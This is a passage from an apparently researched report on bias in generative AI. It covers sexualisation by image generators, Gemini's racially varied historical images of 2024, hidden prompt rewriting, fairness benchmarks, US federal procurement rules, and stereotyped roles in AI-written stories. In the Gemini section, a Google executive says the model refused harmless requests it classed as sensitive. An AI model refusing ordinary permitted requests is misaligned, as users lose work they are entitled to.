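A high score could reflect bias in the classifier rather than the generator. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) checked the same classifier on 200 pictures from another generator. Two researchers first labelled each picture as sexualised or not. The three sets of labels had a consistency of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The classifier labelled fewer pictures as sexualised than either researcher did.

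Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), however, warn in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* that nudity detectors tend to flag more pictures of women than of men, and cite a 2023 investigation by the *Guardian*. Such a detector would inflate any measured gap between women and men. It would distort a comparison of Peruvian and British women much less, unless it also reacted to skin colour or hair. Nobody has yet settled the matter by asking people to rate the pictures without telling them which country the prompt named.

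### Sexual material in the training data

One proposed cause is pornography in the training data. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million captioned pictures from the web. They entered harmless words such as "Latina", "Indian", "Nigerian" and "aunty" on its search page and got back pictures that plainly came from pornographic websites. Stable Diffusion's training pictures come from LAION-5B, the collection's larger successor.

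The search page used CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, so the fault could have been in the search rather than the collection. To rule this out, Birhane and colleagues took every entry whose caption contained a given word and counted how many also had one of seven sexual terms in the caption or web address. The share was 28.2 per cent for "Latina" (10,658 of 37,769 entries), 34.1 per cent for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 16.4 per cent for "nun".

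The count is crude. The seven terms include "adult" and "hot", and a program that looks for strings of letters will also find "hot" in "photo" and "hotel". The count also has no comparison figure for a word such as "British" or "Swedish", so it shows that sexual terms are common around "Latina" but not that they are more common there than elsewhere. However, Doh and colleagues cite a separate count that supports this finding, a Bloomberg report that 20 per cent of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms.

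Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a program to label the gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the collection. For each of some 2,000 words, such as "sailor" or "client", they compared the share of women in pictures whose captions contained the word with the share in pictures that two early versions of Stable Diffusion produced for it. The share in the collection explained about 64 per cent of the variation in the share in the output, so what appears beside a word in the data evidently carries over to a large extent. The study did not look at sexual content, and its results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. The use of "Latina" in the captions therefore probably leads to half-dressed women in the output, but nobody has measured this.

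### Associations in CLIP and in scoring models

The other proposed cause is CLIP itself, which Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and the more similar two lists are, the better the match. Wolfe and colleagues used this to test nine CLIP models. They collected 20 ordinary photographs of female doctors and 20 of male doctors, and did the same for scientists and chief executives. For each photograph they calculated s, its average similarity to sexual phrases such as "person to kiss" minus its average similarity to job titles such as "physician". The size of the bias is then

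d = (average s for women − average s for men) / standard deviation of s

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Women had significantly stronger sexual associations in eight of the nine models for business, in seven for medicine and in three for science. In the CLIP model that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, d was 1.11 for medicine and 0.68 for business, but −0.07 for science, a negligible effect.

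A second experiment used photographs of ten women showing anger, sadness or happiness, once in a black shirt and once in a black bra. Most of the models associated anger more with the shirt photographs than with the bra photographs, which fits psychological research in which people attributed fewer feelings to sexualised women. Stable Diffusion's CLIP model showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, and for strong happiness the effect was reversed. The evidence about this model is therefore mixed. Neither experiment can explain differences between nationalities, because the experiment with professionals compared only women with men and all ten women in the second were white.

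CLIP can produce sexual pictures even without a generator like Stable Diffusion. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) ran CLIP in reverse to obtain pictures that it rates as a good match for a phrase. Some were sexual, even for "a beautiful landscape". CLIP also learned from captioned web pictures, so the two proposed causes probably have the same origin. If so, a developer who cleaned only the generator's training pictures would leave part of the problem in place.

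More recent work also examines the scoring models that developers train on human ratings and use to tune a generator or pick its best outputs. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what these models score highly in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They left three open generators unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise, step by step, to raise the picture's score. The prompts named a race, a gender and an everyday activity, such as holding a mobile phone.

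Optimising pictures for a higher score from PickScore, a widely used model meant to measure image quality, raised the share that a nudity classifier flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous users of a web app, so their tastes may be the source. The method optimises for the score more strongly than normal use would, and the figures do not measure how often an ordinary user would get such a picture.

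### Filtering the data and blocking the outputs

Developers can remove sexual pictures from the training data, which changes what the model learns, or block them after generation. Removal depends on the filter's accuracy, and LAION-400M's own labels were poor. Of the 10,658 "Latina" entries with sexual terms, only 918 were labelled unsafe, while 4,013 were labelled unlikely to be unsafe. Filtering also leaves in the many pictures that are suggestive but not explicit. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version that Ghosh and Caliskan tested, was already trained on filtered data.

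Blocking outputs does not change the model. The filter replaces the worst images with black squares, but the images that pass can be just as unequal as before. Ghosh and Caliskan also briefly tried Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that suppresses sexual content. Prompts that had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 now scored between 0.4 and 0.5, still higher than the score for images of American women without it.

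Both methods have a drawback if the filter wrongly flags harmless pictures of women more often than those of men. Suppose it rejects 10 per cent of the harmless pictures of women and 2 per cent of those of men. From a million harmless pictures of each, it would keep 900,000 of women and 980,000 of men. The rejected pictures of women would probably show swimmers, dancers and others with bare arms or legs, leaving the model with fewer examples of women who show skin for ordinary reasons. When the same filter checks outputs, it blocks plain portraits of women more often than plain portraits of men.

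### Newer models

Better filtering has not closed the gap between women and men in the later models that researchers have tested. Doh and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 3.5 Medium, whose developer used nudity classifiers, rankings of visual appeal and machine-written captions to prepare the data. They generated 13,200 images with each model, from prompts such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". In both versions, women showed more of the neck, shoulders and cleavage than men, whatever the adjective, and the nudity classifier flagged them more often. A biased classifier would distort this comparison the most, but the researchers' own inspection of the images supports the result.

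The newer version also beautifies women by default. When the prompt had no adjective, its images of women resembled those it produced for "attractive" women more than those for "unattractive" women. By one of the researchers' two measures, its images of men were closer to the "unattractive" ones. Version 2.1 had no such general tendency. Both beautification and sexualisation emphasise women's looks more than men's, though beautifying a face is different from sexualising a body.

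*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used human raters instead of a classifier to compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with F-Lite, which its developer trained only on pictures labelled safe for work. Sixty social media users, nearly all of them women, rated 1,200 full-length pictures of men, women and non-binary people on a six-point scale from safe to unsafe. About 22 per cent of the ratings fell in the unsafe half of the scale, with no significant difference between the two models. Stable Diffusion 3.5's training data had also been filtered, which weakens the result as evidence that filtering has little effect. The 22 per cent covers pictures of all genders, and most of the prompts described a body or face in some detail, so it is not a rate for women or for plain requests.

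Dinkar and colleagues report that raters judged images of women from neutral prompts to be less sexualised than images of men from flattering prompts, which appears to contradict the rest of the evidence. The direction of this result is doubtful. The statistics program they used, statsmodels, subtracts the first group in each pair from the second, which would mean their table puts the women 0.62 points higher. The result should not count for either side until someone checks the original ratings.

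All these audits, including the one by Abdel Magid and colleagues, used open models, which researchers can run without a company's filters. The large commercial services usually check both prompts and pictures, so their users may see far fewer sexualised images. The audits also provide little evidence about nationality, so the evidence for the large differences that Ghosh and Caliskan found in 2023 still comes mainly from their own study of one model.

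### Edited pictures of real women

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, thousands of men on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make and share sexual images of real women without their consent, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). Unlike a skewed portrayal, this sexual content was what users asked for, and each image harms a particular woman who can be recognised by herself and people who know her. The harm is clear from a single image and would be just as great if men were edited as often. The Venezuelan women pictured in Ghosh and Caliskan's study are not real, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many images. Lensa combined elements of both problems by putting a real user's likeness on a sexualised body she had not asked for. The two problems may share a cause if Grok learned from similar data, but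 xAI has not disclosed its training data.

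## Gemini's pictures of historical people and the rules that followed

Filters can block sexualised pictures, but they don't correct a generator that shows nearly every doctor as a white man. Google tried to correct such skews by making its system vary the people it showed. It gave its chatbot, Gemini, the ability to generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024, but withdrew the feature three weeks later because the system had also varied the people in historical scenes.

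### The events of February 2024

According to MobileSyrup (2024), users who asked Gemini for groups of Nazi-era German soldiers got people of several races, and requests for figures such as the American Founding Fathers also produced people who were not white. Gizmodo (2024) also reported pictures of Black Vikings and wrote that Gemini apparently refused to generate white people. The evidence is mostly screenshots that users chose to post, which show that Gemini made such pictures but not how often.

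The pictures spread quickly, and Google stopped Gemini from generating people on Thursday 22 February, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* and Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reported. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) described two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it classed as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

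He also defended the aim of showing a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably does not want players of only one ethnicity. But he said that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for. Google and its critics therefore agreed on how the German soldiers should have looked.

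Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again in August 2024, at first only for paying subscribers. Its later generators may have lost the default variety altogether. Balestri's audit used prompts such as "a person", and the overall share of white people in the results implies that they appeared in more than 92 per cent of the pictures from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. None of the prompts named a date, so the audit did not test how the newer model depicts a German soldier of 1943.

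### How prompt rewriting works

Raghavan wrote only that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could mean further training, hidden instructions or both. Prompt rewriting is the likelier explanation. The chatbot relied on a separate generator, Imagen 2, and changing the words that reach a generator is much cheaper than retraining it. For the request "a doctor", a typical version would work like this:

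1. The chatbot's language model receives the request together with the developer's standing instructions.
2. One instruction tells the model to check whether the request names a race or gender and, if it does not, to add one.
3. The model writes four longer prompts, such as "a South Asian woman working as a doctor" and "a Black man working as a doctor".
4. The generator makes a picture from each prompt, and the user sees four different doctors, usually without seeing the added words.

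The language model writes all four prompts together, so it can avoid the overshooting that happens when a user asks for "diversity" one picture at a time.

If the rule picks one of four racial groups, one of them white, at random for each picture, at least one of the four doctors will be non-white in 255 of every 256 sets. This is an improvement for doctors because the request left race open, doctors of every race exist, and the user sees more than the kind of doctor that the training data made most probable.

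The same rule fails for "a German soldier in 1943". The request contains no racial word, so the rule adds one, and on average three of every four soldiers will be non-white. Yet the date and the army already imply that the soldier is almost certainly white. The German forces included Asian units, such as the Indian Legion of about 3,000 men, but these were a small fraction of the roughly 18 million who served.

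The rule checks for words such as "Black" or "white", but the relevant information is in "German" and "1943". A better rule would be to determine who could have been in the scene and vary people only within those limits. That requires historical knowledge, and some requests are ambiguous even with it. For example, "a pope" doesn't specify a date, and although every pope so far has been a man, the user may be illustrating a novel about the first woman to hold the office.

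### Testing pictures of the past

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested how well image generators depict different historical periods. They wrote prompts combining 100 everyday activities, such as farming and listening to music, with ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st, as in "A person listening to music in the 18th century". They tested three open models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, but not Gemini. Each model made ten pictures per combination, giving a collection of 30,000 called HistVis.

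To find objects from the wrong period, the researchers used the language model GPT-4o to list likely anachronisms for each prompt and write a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether the person is using headphones. Three AI models then answered the questions for every picture, and the majority answer was used. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst. The method flagged 20 per cent of its pictures of the 19th century and 25 per cent of those of the 1930s. Examples from the collection include headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s.

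The exact rates of anachronism are uncertain. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, the method agreed with the majority of human raters 75 per cent of the time. If those raters found anachronisms in about a quarter of the pictures, a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with them just as often. Headphones and laptops do appear in the pictures, however, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić infer that the activity in a prompt often influences the picture more than the date does.

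For race and gender, they labelled faces with a classifier called FairFace and compared the results with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity in each period. If GPT-4o estimated that 30 per cent of people cooking were men and the pictures showed 70 per cent, men would be overrepresented by 40 percentage points. FLUX.1 tended to show too many men by this standard, even in cooking, where GPT-4o estimated a female majority until the 20th century. But its pictures of education in the 17th and 18th centuries leaned towards women, while GPT-4o estimated male majorities. All three models generally showed too many white people, although some activities, such as farming and religion, had spikes of people who were not white.

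The researchers acknowledge that an AI model's estimate is a weak substitute for the historical record. They could check GPT-4o against published statistics for only three of the 20 categories of activity, and only from the 19th century on. Its average error in those checks was about 4.6 points, but the statistics covered gender and continent, not race.

The HistVis prompts also don't specify a place. Most 18th-century farmers lived in Asia, so a Chinese or Indian farmer fits the prompt at least as well as a French one, and the right share of white people depends on which part of the world the user has in mind. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't have this ambiguity. HistVis therefore measures what image generators show by default when a historical prompt is vague, while Gemini failed on specific prompts. A test for Gemini's failure would specify a place and a role in each prompt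 and take its baseline from censuses, army records or historians' estimates.

### When to treat groups differently

Gemini's error may come from how researchers generally define fairness. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. A model can pass such tests by ignoring group differences. The researchers call the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to "difference awareness". Their examples of models lacking it include the German soldiers and Gemini's suggestion that Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, play the last emperor of China.

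They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the groups differ in a way that affects the right answer, and in the other half the right answer is to treat them alike. Four sets concern facts, including American law. For example, a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but generally has to accommodate a hijab. The other four depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Someone who rejects those values can still use the factual sets.

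What the German soldiers looked like is a matter of fact. The prompt "a doctor" resembles a third kind of question, which Wang and colleagues left out because such questions do not specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

They score each model on two measures:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

For questions where the groups differ, A is the number of answers that pick the correct group, B the number that pick the wrong group, and C the number of "no difference" answers. For questions with no relevant difference, D and E are the numbers of answers that wrongly single out one group or the other. Random guessing scores one third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that always answers "no difference", much like the rule that varied the German soldiers, scores 0 on difference awareness.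 A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten language models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, the two fairest by popular tests, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness, so the problem may persist as models improve.

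The researchers also added instructions such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they should not. These tests are the closest experimental parallel to a hidden diversity instruction, although the questions were multiple-choice text and four of the eight sets were specific to the United States.

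*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers another explanation for such low scores. It argues that models often have information about the relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify it and decide what follows from it in a single step. Its method separates the two steps and outperformed one-step methods across four benchmarks and ten models. An image system could likewise establish who could have been in a scene before deciding whether to vary the people.

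### The executive order of July 2025

The Gemini pictures later became an argument for federal rules. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and told an audience in Washington that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers what federal agencies buy and does not regulate private use.

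The order's opening section cites "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It attributes this to training that put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) above accuracy. Raghavan instead said that Google wanted both variety and accuracy but failed to account for requests where the two conflict. The pictures are consistent with either explanation, and the order gives no further evidence for its own.

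Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

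The order defines a large language model by its "natural-language responses", so its binding terms don't cover a pure image generator, even though two of the order's three examples of bias involve pictures. The order may still cover the part of a system like Gemini that rewrites prompts, because that part is a language model. Under the exception for visible judgments, a developer could arguably keep a variety rule for prompts like "a doctor" if users could easily read the rule, but the accuracy principle would still apply to historical scenes.

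In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to carry out the order. Agencies must ask sellers of language models for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for hidden instructions, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. Agencies that buy image tools must follow the memo's guidance "where practicable". The memo set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for new procurement procedures and expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise.

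*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, called the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure. The firm also considered the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI until then, since the government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services and its terms can change how companies design their products.

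### Federal contracts in 2026

Agencies then had to turn the two principles into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted several versions of a clause. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the March draft required "commercial efforts" to supply a neutral tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas" such as DEI. The law firm Jenner & Block noted that the June draft dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to ensure compliance. According to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, critics of the draft included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the neutrality requirement was one of the industry's complaints.

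GSA's final clause, which took effect on 19 October, is much milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the principles. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature. It would therefore apply to a system like Gemini but probably not to a separate image generator.

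Other departments have kept closer to the original principles. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to test for ideological and demographic bias and to correct, at their own expense, any serious bias that the government identifies. The department can withhold payment from those that don't. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provides template wording that buyers can adapt.

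The bias tests that the Energy Department requires must include "prompt-pair" tests where feasible. In these, a tester changes one detail of a prompt, such as a political party or racial group, and compares the answers. Such a test could have detected Gemini's refusals, for example if the model declined to show a white family but agreed to show a Black one. It would probably have missed the inaccurate pictures of German soldiers, because a system that mixes races in every picture treats all groups alike. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in most fairness tests. Detecting the inaccuracy requires a test with known historical answers, and the clause calls for accuracy tests only in general terms.

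### Variety, accuracy and political neutrality

The best argument for varying the people in generated images by default is that an image generator has no neutral setting. If a developer adds no rule for "a doctor", the images still over-represent some groups, and the developer is better placed than any single user to notice the skew. On this view, Google had a sound rule but applied it too widely.

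The case for accuracy is stronger for scenes set in a specific historical period, and it doesn't require hostility to diversity. All 55 delegates to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787 were white men, and about 25 of them owned slaves. A picture with Black and female delegates hides that exclusion and makes the founders look fairer than they were. Pictures of racially mixed Nazi soldiers likewise obscure what the regime stood for, and a pupil who sees such a picture in a lesson may not know enough to doubt it.

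Historical accuracy is a less useful guide when a request names no place or date, or when historians lack good records of who was present. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić treat historical plausibility as one standard among several, and cite research suggesting that people accept diversity in pictures more readily when it is open and fits the context.

Critics of the federal rules object that officials cannot define "ideological" content without making a political judgment. The order classes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts, although researchers study both empirically, and it names no comparable ideas from the political right. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but warns that the government could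 call content "ideological" just to reject companies whose outputs it dislikes. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considers the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

Enforcement raises a similar concern. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that the guidance lets sellers evaluate their own models and requires changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation belongs to a coalition that complained to the budget office about Grok, citing outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. As of March 2026 the administration was still expanding Grok's use. Hickok is a party to the dispute, but if the government keeps using a model that can produce such claims, the accuracy principle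 has had little force in practice.

The government can reply that it is acting as a customer, and any buyer may refuse a product that gives its staff false history. The order also lets sellers meet the neutrality requirement through disclosure, and the Energy Department's clause protects every party and viewpoint in the same terms. This is a good defence of the accuracy principle, because historical facts such as who signed the Declaration of Independence do not change with the president, but a poor one of tests for "unsolicited ideological content", which let officials decide what counts. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thinks GSA's final wording leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did but does not remove the risk.

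Part of the dispute concerns changes that users cannot see, and there is a practical remedy for those. Wang and colleagues recommend offering users several options when a request is ambiguous. Their example is translating the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which does not specify gender, as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". An image system could display the words it had added to the prompt "a doctor" and let the user change or delete them.

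## Dominant and subordinate characters in generated stories

People who ask for a story usually don't name the characters, so the language model has to supply the names. If the story is about a doctor and a patient, or a tutor and a pupil, the names also determine which groups appear as helpers and which as people who need help.

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues counted these choices in 500,000 very short stories. Between August and November 2023, they collected 100,000 from each of five models: OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The prompts were open-ended, naming no race or gender. They covered 15 school subjects, 15 occupations and 20 situations between partners, friends or siblings, which the researchers call Learning, Labor and Love.

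Each situation had a neutral version, such as "an American student who excels in science class", and a version with two unequal characters, such as "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". The researchers call the first character dominant and the second subordinate. In other unequal versions, a doctor treats a patient or one partner pays the bill on a date. The subordinate characters in these examples need help but don't serve anyone, so the study is more about dependence than servitude.

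### Reading gender and race from a story

The researchers inferred gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "mother". To find these in so many stories, they fine-tuned ChatGPT 3.5 on 150 hand-labelled examples. In a test on 4,600 stories, 98 per cent of the model's gender labels were correct, and it found 97 per cent of those it should have found.

Race is harder to identify because the stories seldom mention it. About nine in ten gave the characters only first names, so the researchers used Florida voter records, in which 27.4 million people had stated their race. For each first name, they calculated the share of voters in each racial group. Of the voters called Maria, 72.3 per cent are Latine, the researchers' gender-neutral word for Hispanic or Latino.

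They then divided each character among the groups in fractions, so a character called Maria adds 0.723 to the Latine total and 0.277 to the other groups combined. The 550 Marias in the neutral school stories added about 398 to the Latine total and 152 to the rest. Assigning every Maria to the most likely group would have added all 550 to the Latine total. The same method would count every John as white, although 12 per cent of the Johns in the records are not.

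The Florida records have no separate category for Middle Eastern or North African people, or for Pacific Islanders. For these two groups, the researchers used the names of people from the relevant countries who have Wikipedia articles, which is much weaker evidence.

### The three ratios

The first measure compares the neutral stories with the American population:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the population

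White characters made up 71.0 to 84.1 per cent of the total, depending on the model and the area of life, compared with a census figure of 59.3 per cent for 2021. This gives a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.4. The median ratios for other racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, and the ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10. The records account for a little of the white surplus, because Florida's voters are 63.9 per cent white and names drawn from the records at random would give a ratio of 1.08.

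The second measure uses only the stories with unequal characters:

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the dependent role. Each of these stories has one role of each kind, so the raw counts are enough to calculate the ratio for a single name. In the school stories, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times, a ratio of 37.3. John was the struggling student 3,005 times and the star student 5,239 times, a ratio of 0.57.

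Many names are common in several groups, which blurs the fractional count. The third measure, the median racialised subordination ratio, therefore concentrates on distinctive names:

median over t of [p(race | subordinate, gender, share > t) / p(race | dominant, gender, share > t)]

For each gender, the researchers calculated the subordination ratio using only names whose share for the group was above a threshold. They repeated this for every whole-number threshold from 1 to 100 per cent and took the median of the results. Juan, which is 86.9 per cent Latine, counts only at thresholds up to 86 per cent.

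### Who helps and who needs help

The table shows how often some of the most common distinctive names appeared in each role, added up over the five models.

| Name | Main group | Star student | Struggling student | Dominant at work | Subordinate at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 10,925 | 5,939 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| John | White | 5,239 | 3,005 | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Maria | Latine | 364 | 13,580 | 333 | 4,087 |
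| Juan | Latine | 12 | 2,213 | 0 | 186 |
| Jamal | Black | 40 | 211 | 1 | 154 |
| Amari | Black | 1,251 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Priya | Asian | 52 | 21 | 0 | 490 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 134 | 0 | 46 |

A character named Maria was the struggling student in 18 per cent of the 75,000 school stories with unequal characters, and the star student in 0.5 per cent. The name appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the neutral school stories, so the models rarely used it except for struggling students.

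Gender had different effects at school and at work. White women were mostly star students (subordination ratio 0.25), and white men were mostly dominant at work (0.69). Asian women were also more often stars than strugglers at school (0.45), but at work they were far more often subordinate than dominant (3.75). Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 at school. When a man and a woman in a couple had unequal finances, the man was the wealthier partner in 66 per cent of stories.

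The researchers used the third measure to compare four minority groups, split by gender, across the five models and three areas of life. In 104 of the 120 combinations, the group was more often subordinate than dominant. For white men and women, this happened in one combination out of 30. The highest ratio the article quotes is 1,308.6, for Latine men in Claude 2.0's school stories. Amari and Priya are the main exceptions in the table, and PaLM 2 wrote all the school stories in which they were stars.

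The researchers also read samples of the stories and found two recurring plots. In one, the dependent character is a foreigner who has yet to adjust. Claude 2.0 wrote about Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class, although Spanish is her first language. In the other, a white saviour helps the dependent character, and the point of the story is the saviour's goodness. In one example, a social worker called Sara finds food and a payment plan for Jamal, a father of three who has lost his job. Indigenous characters were rare and had very few roles, with 12 of the 13 Inuit characters appearing as sick patients.

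### How far the ratios can be trusted

According to the article's abstract, the models are "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate minority characters. The results for omission are much smaller. The lowest representation ratio for any racial group is 0.22, which means that the group appears about four and a half times less often than its share of the population would predict. The overall subordination ratios are also modest, and the highest the article quotes is 7.70.

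Only the ratios for distinctive names reach the hundreds. The direction of these results is secure, but their size means little, partly because some depend on very few stories. Juan's ratio at school is 2,213 / 12 = 184, but because the denominator is only 12 stories, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 105 to 325. Ahmed was never a star student, so calculating his ratio would require dividing by zero. The researchers add a small number to the counts for such names. If that number is one, Ahmed's ratio is 135, and it would probably keep growing if the models wrote more stories.

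A more serious problem is that in every unequal prompt the article quotes, "American" describes only the dominant character. This contrast may have made a foreign second character more likely, which would help explain the newcomers from Mexico, Egypt and India. If "American" led the models to choose white names, that would still be a bias, but a different one from a general tendency to put minorities in dependent roles. A prompt about "a star student who mentors a struggling American student" would test this.

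First names are also uncertain evidence of race. The method counts a Black student called Sarah as mostly white, and names vary with age and region as well as race. Florida has many elderly residents and a large Cuban community, so people named Maria or John there may differ from those in Ohio.

The method needs different records outside the United States, which may not exist. Maria is a common name among the majority population in Spain, and France does not collect official statistics on race. The five models are also out of date, since they all date from 2023 and their developers have replaced them.

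### Newer models and explicit labels

The audit of worker profiles by van der Linden and colleagues covers later models, including Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and appears to contradict these results. Averaged over 41 occupations, the share of white workers in the profiles was 31 percentage points below their share in American labour statistics, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above theirs and that of Asian workers 12 points above. Newer models do not explain the reversal, because both studies tested a version of GPT-4, which produced too many white characters in the earlier study and too few white workers in the audit.

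The most likely reason is that each profile had a field for ethnicity, so the model had to state one, whereas a story can leave race unstated and use a name such as John. A model may well give varied ethnicities when it has to state one and still default to white names when it doesn't.

Part of the reported shortage of white workers also comes from how the statistics count race. American labour figures record Hispanic origin separately from race. Hispanic workers make up about 19 per cent of the workforce, and most of them also count as white. The models gave more than one label to fewer than one per cent of the profiles. A model that produced exactly the right mix of people but labelled each Hispanic worker only "Hispanic" would appear to be short of white workers by roughly 15 points, about half of the reported gap. Van der Linden and colleagues interpret the lack of double labels as a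 near-erasure of mixed-race people, but most of the overlap in the statistics comes from Hispanic workers who are also counted as white.

Hispanic people hold about half of housekeeping jobs in the United States, but they held nearly all of them in the audit's AI-generated profiles. Gemini 2.5 is the clearest case because it made 99.9 per cent of housekeepers and 96.0 per cent of cooks Hispanic, even though the racial variety in its profiles was otherwise close to the workforce's. It also made 85 per cent of software developers women, compared with 20 per cent in the workforce. Whatever Google did to vary the people in Gemini's outputs had a large effect on a prestigious job and almost none on domestic service. Image generators had already shown housekeepers as women with darker skin.

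Stories from another newer model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, had a different weakness, as nearly all of them had the same plot. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked the model in January 2025 for 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". Typically, someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and puts this right by organising a festival or a similar event. In a story for Ghana, village elders worry about young people with smartphones until the heroine teaches everyone the old dances.

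The stories differed by country mostly in their scenery, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine. Rettberg and Wigers point out that these are what outsiders associate with a country. A local newspaper beside a fjord would instead write about ferries and fish farms.

The stories also played down conflict and contained almost no romance, which makes masters and servants less likely to appear. That isn't evidence that the skew in dependent roles has gone, because the researchers never prompted the model for unequal characters. The study also covered only one small model and one form of prompt. The researchers concentrated their close reading on stories for four countries, although they found nothing new after about ten stories per country.

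### Stories about Black and white women

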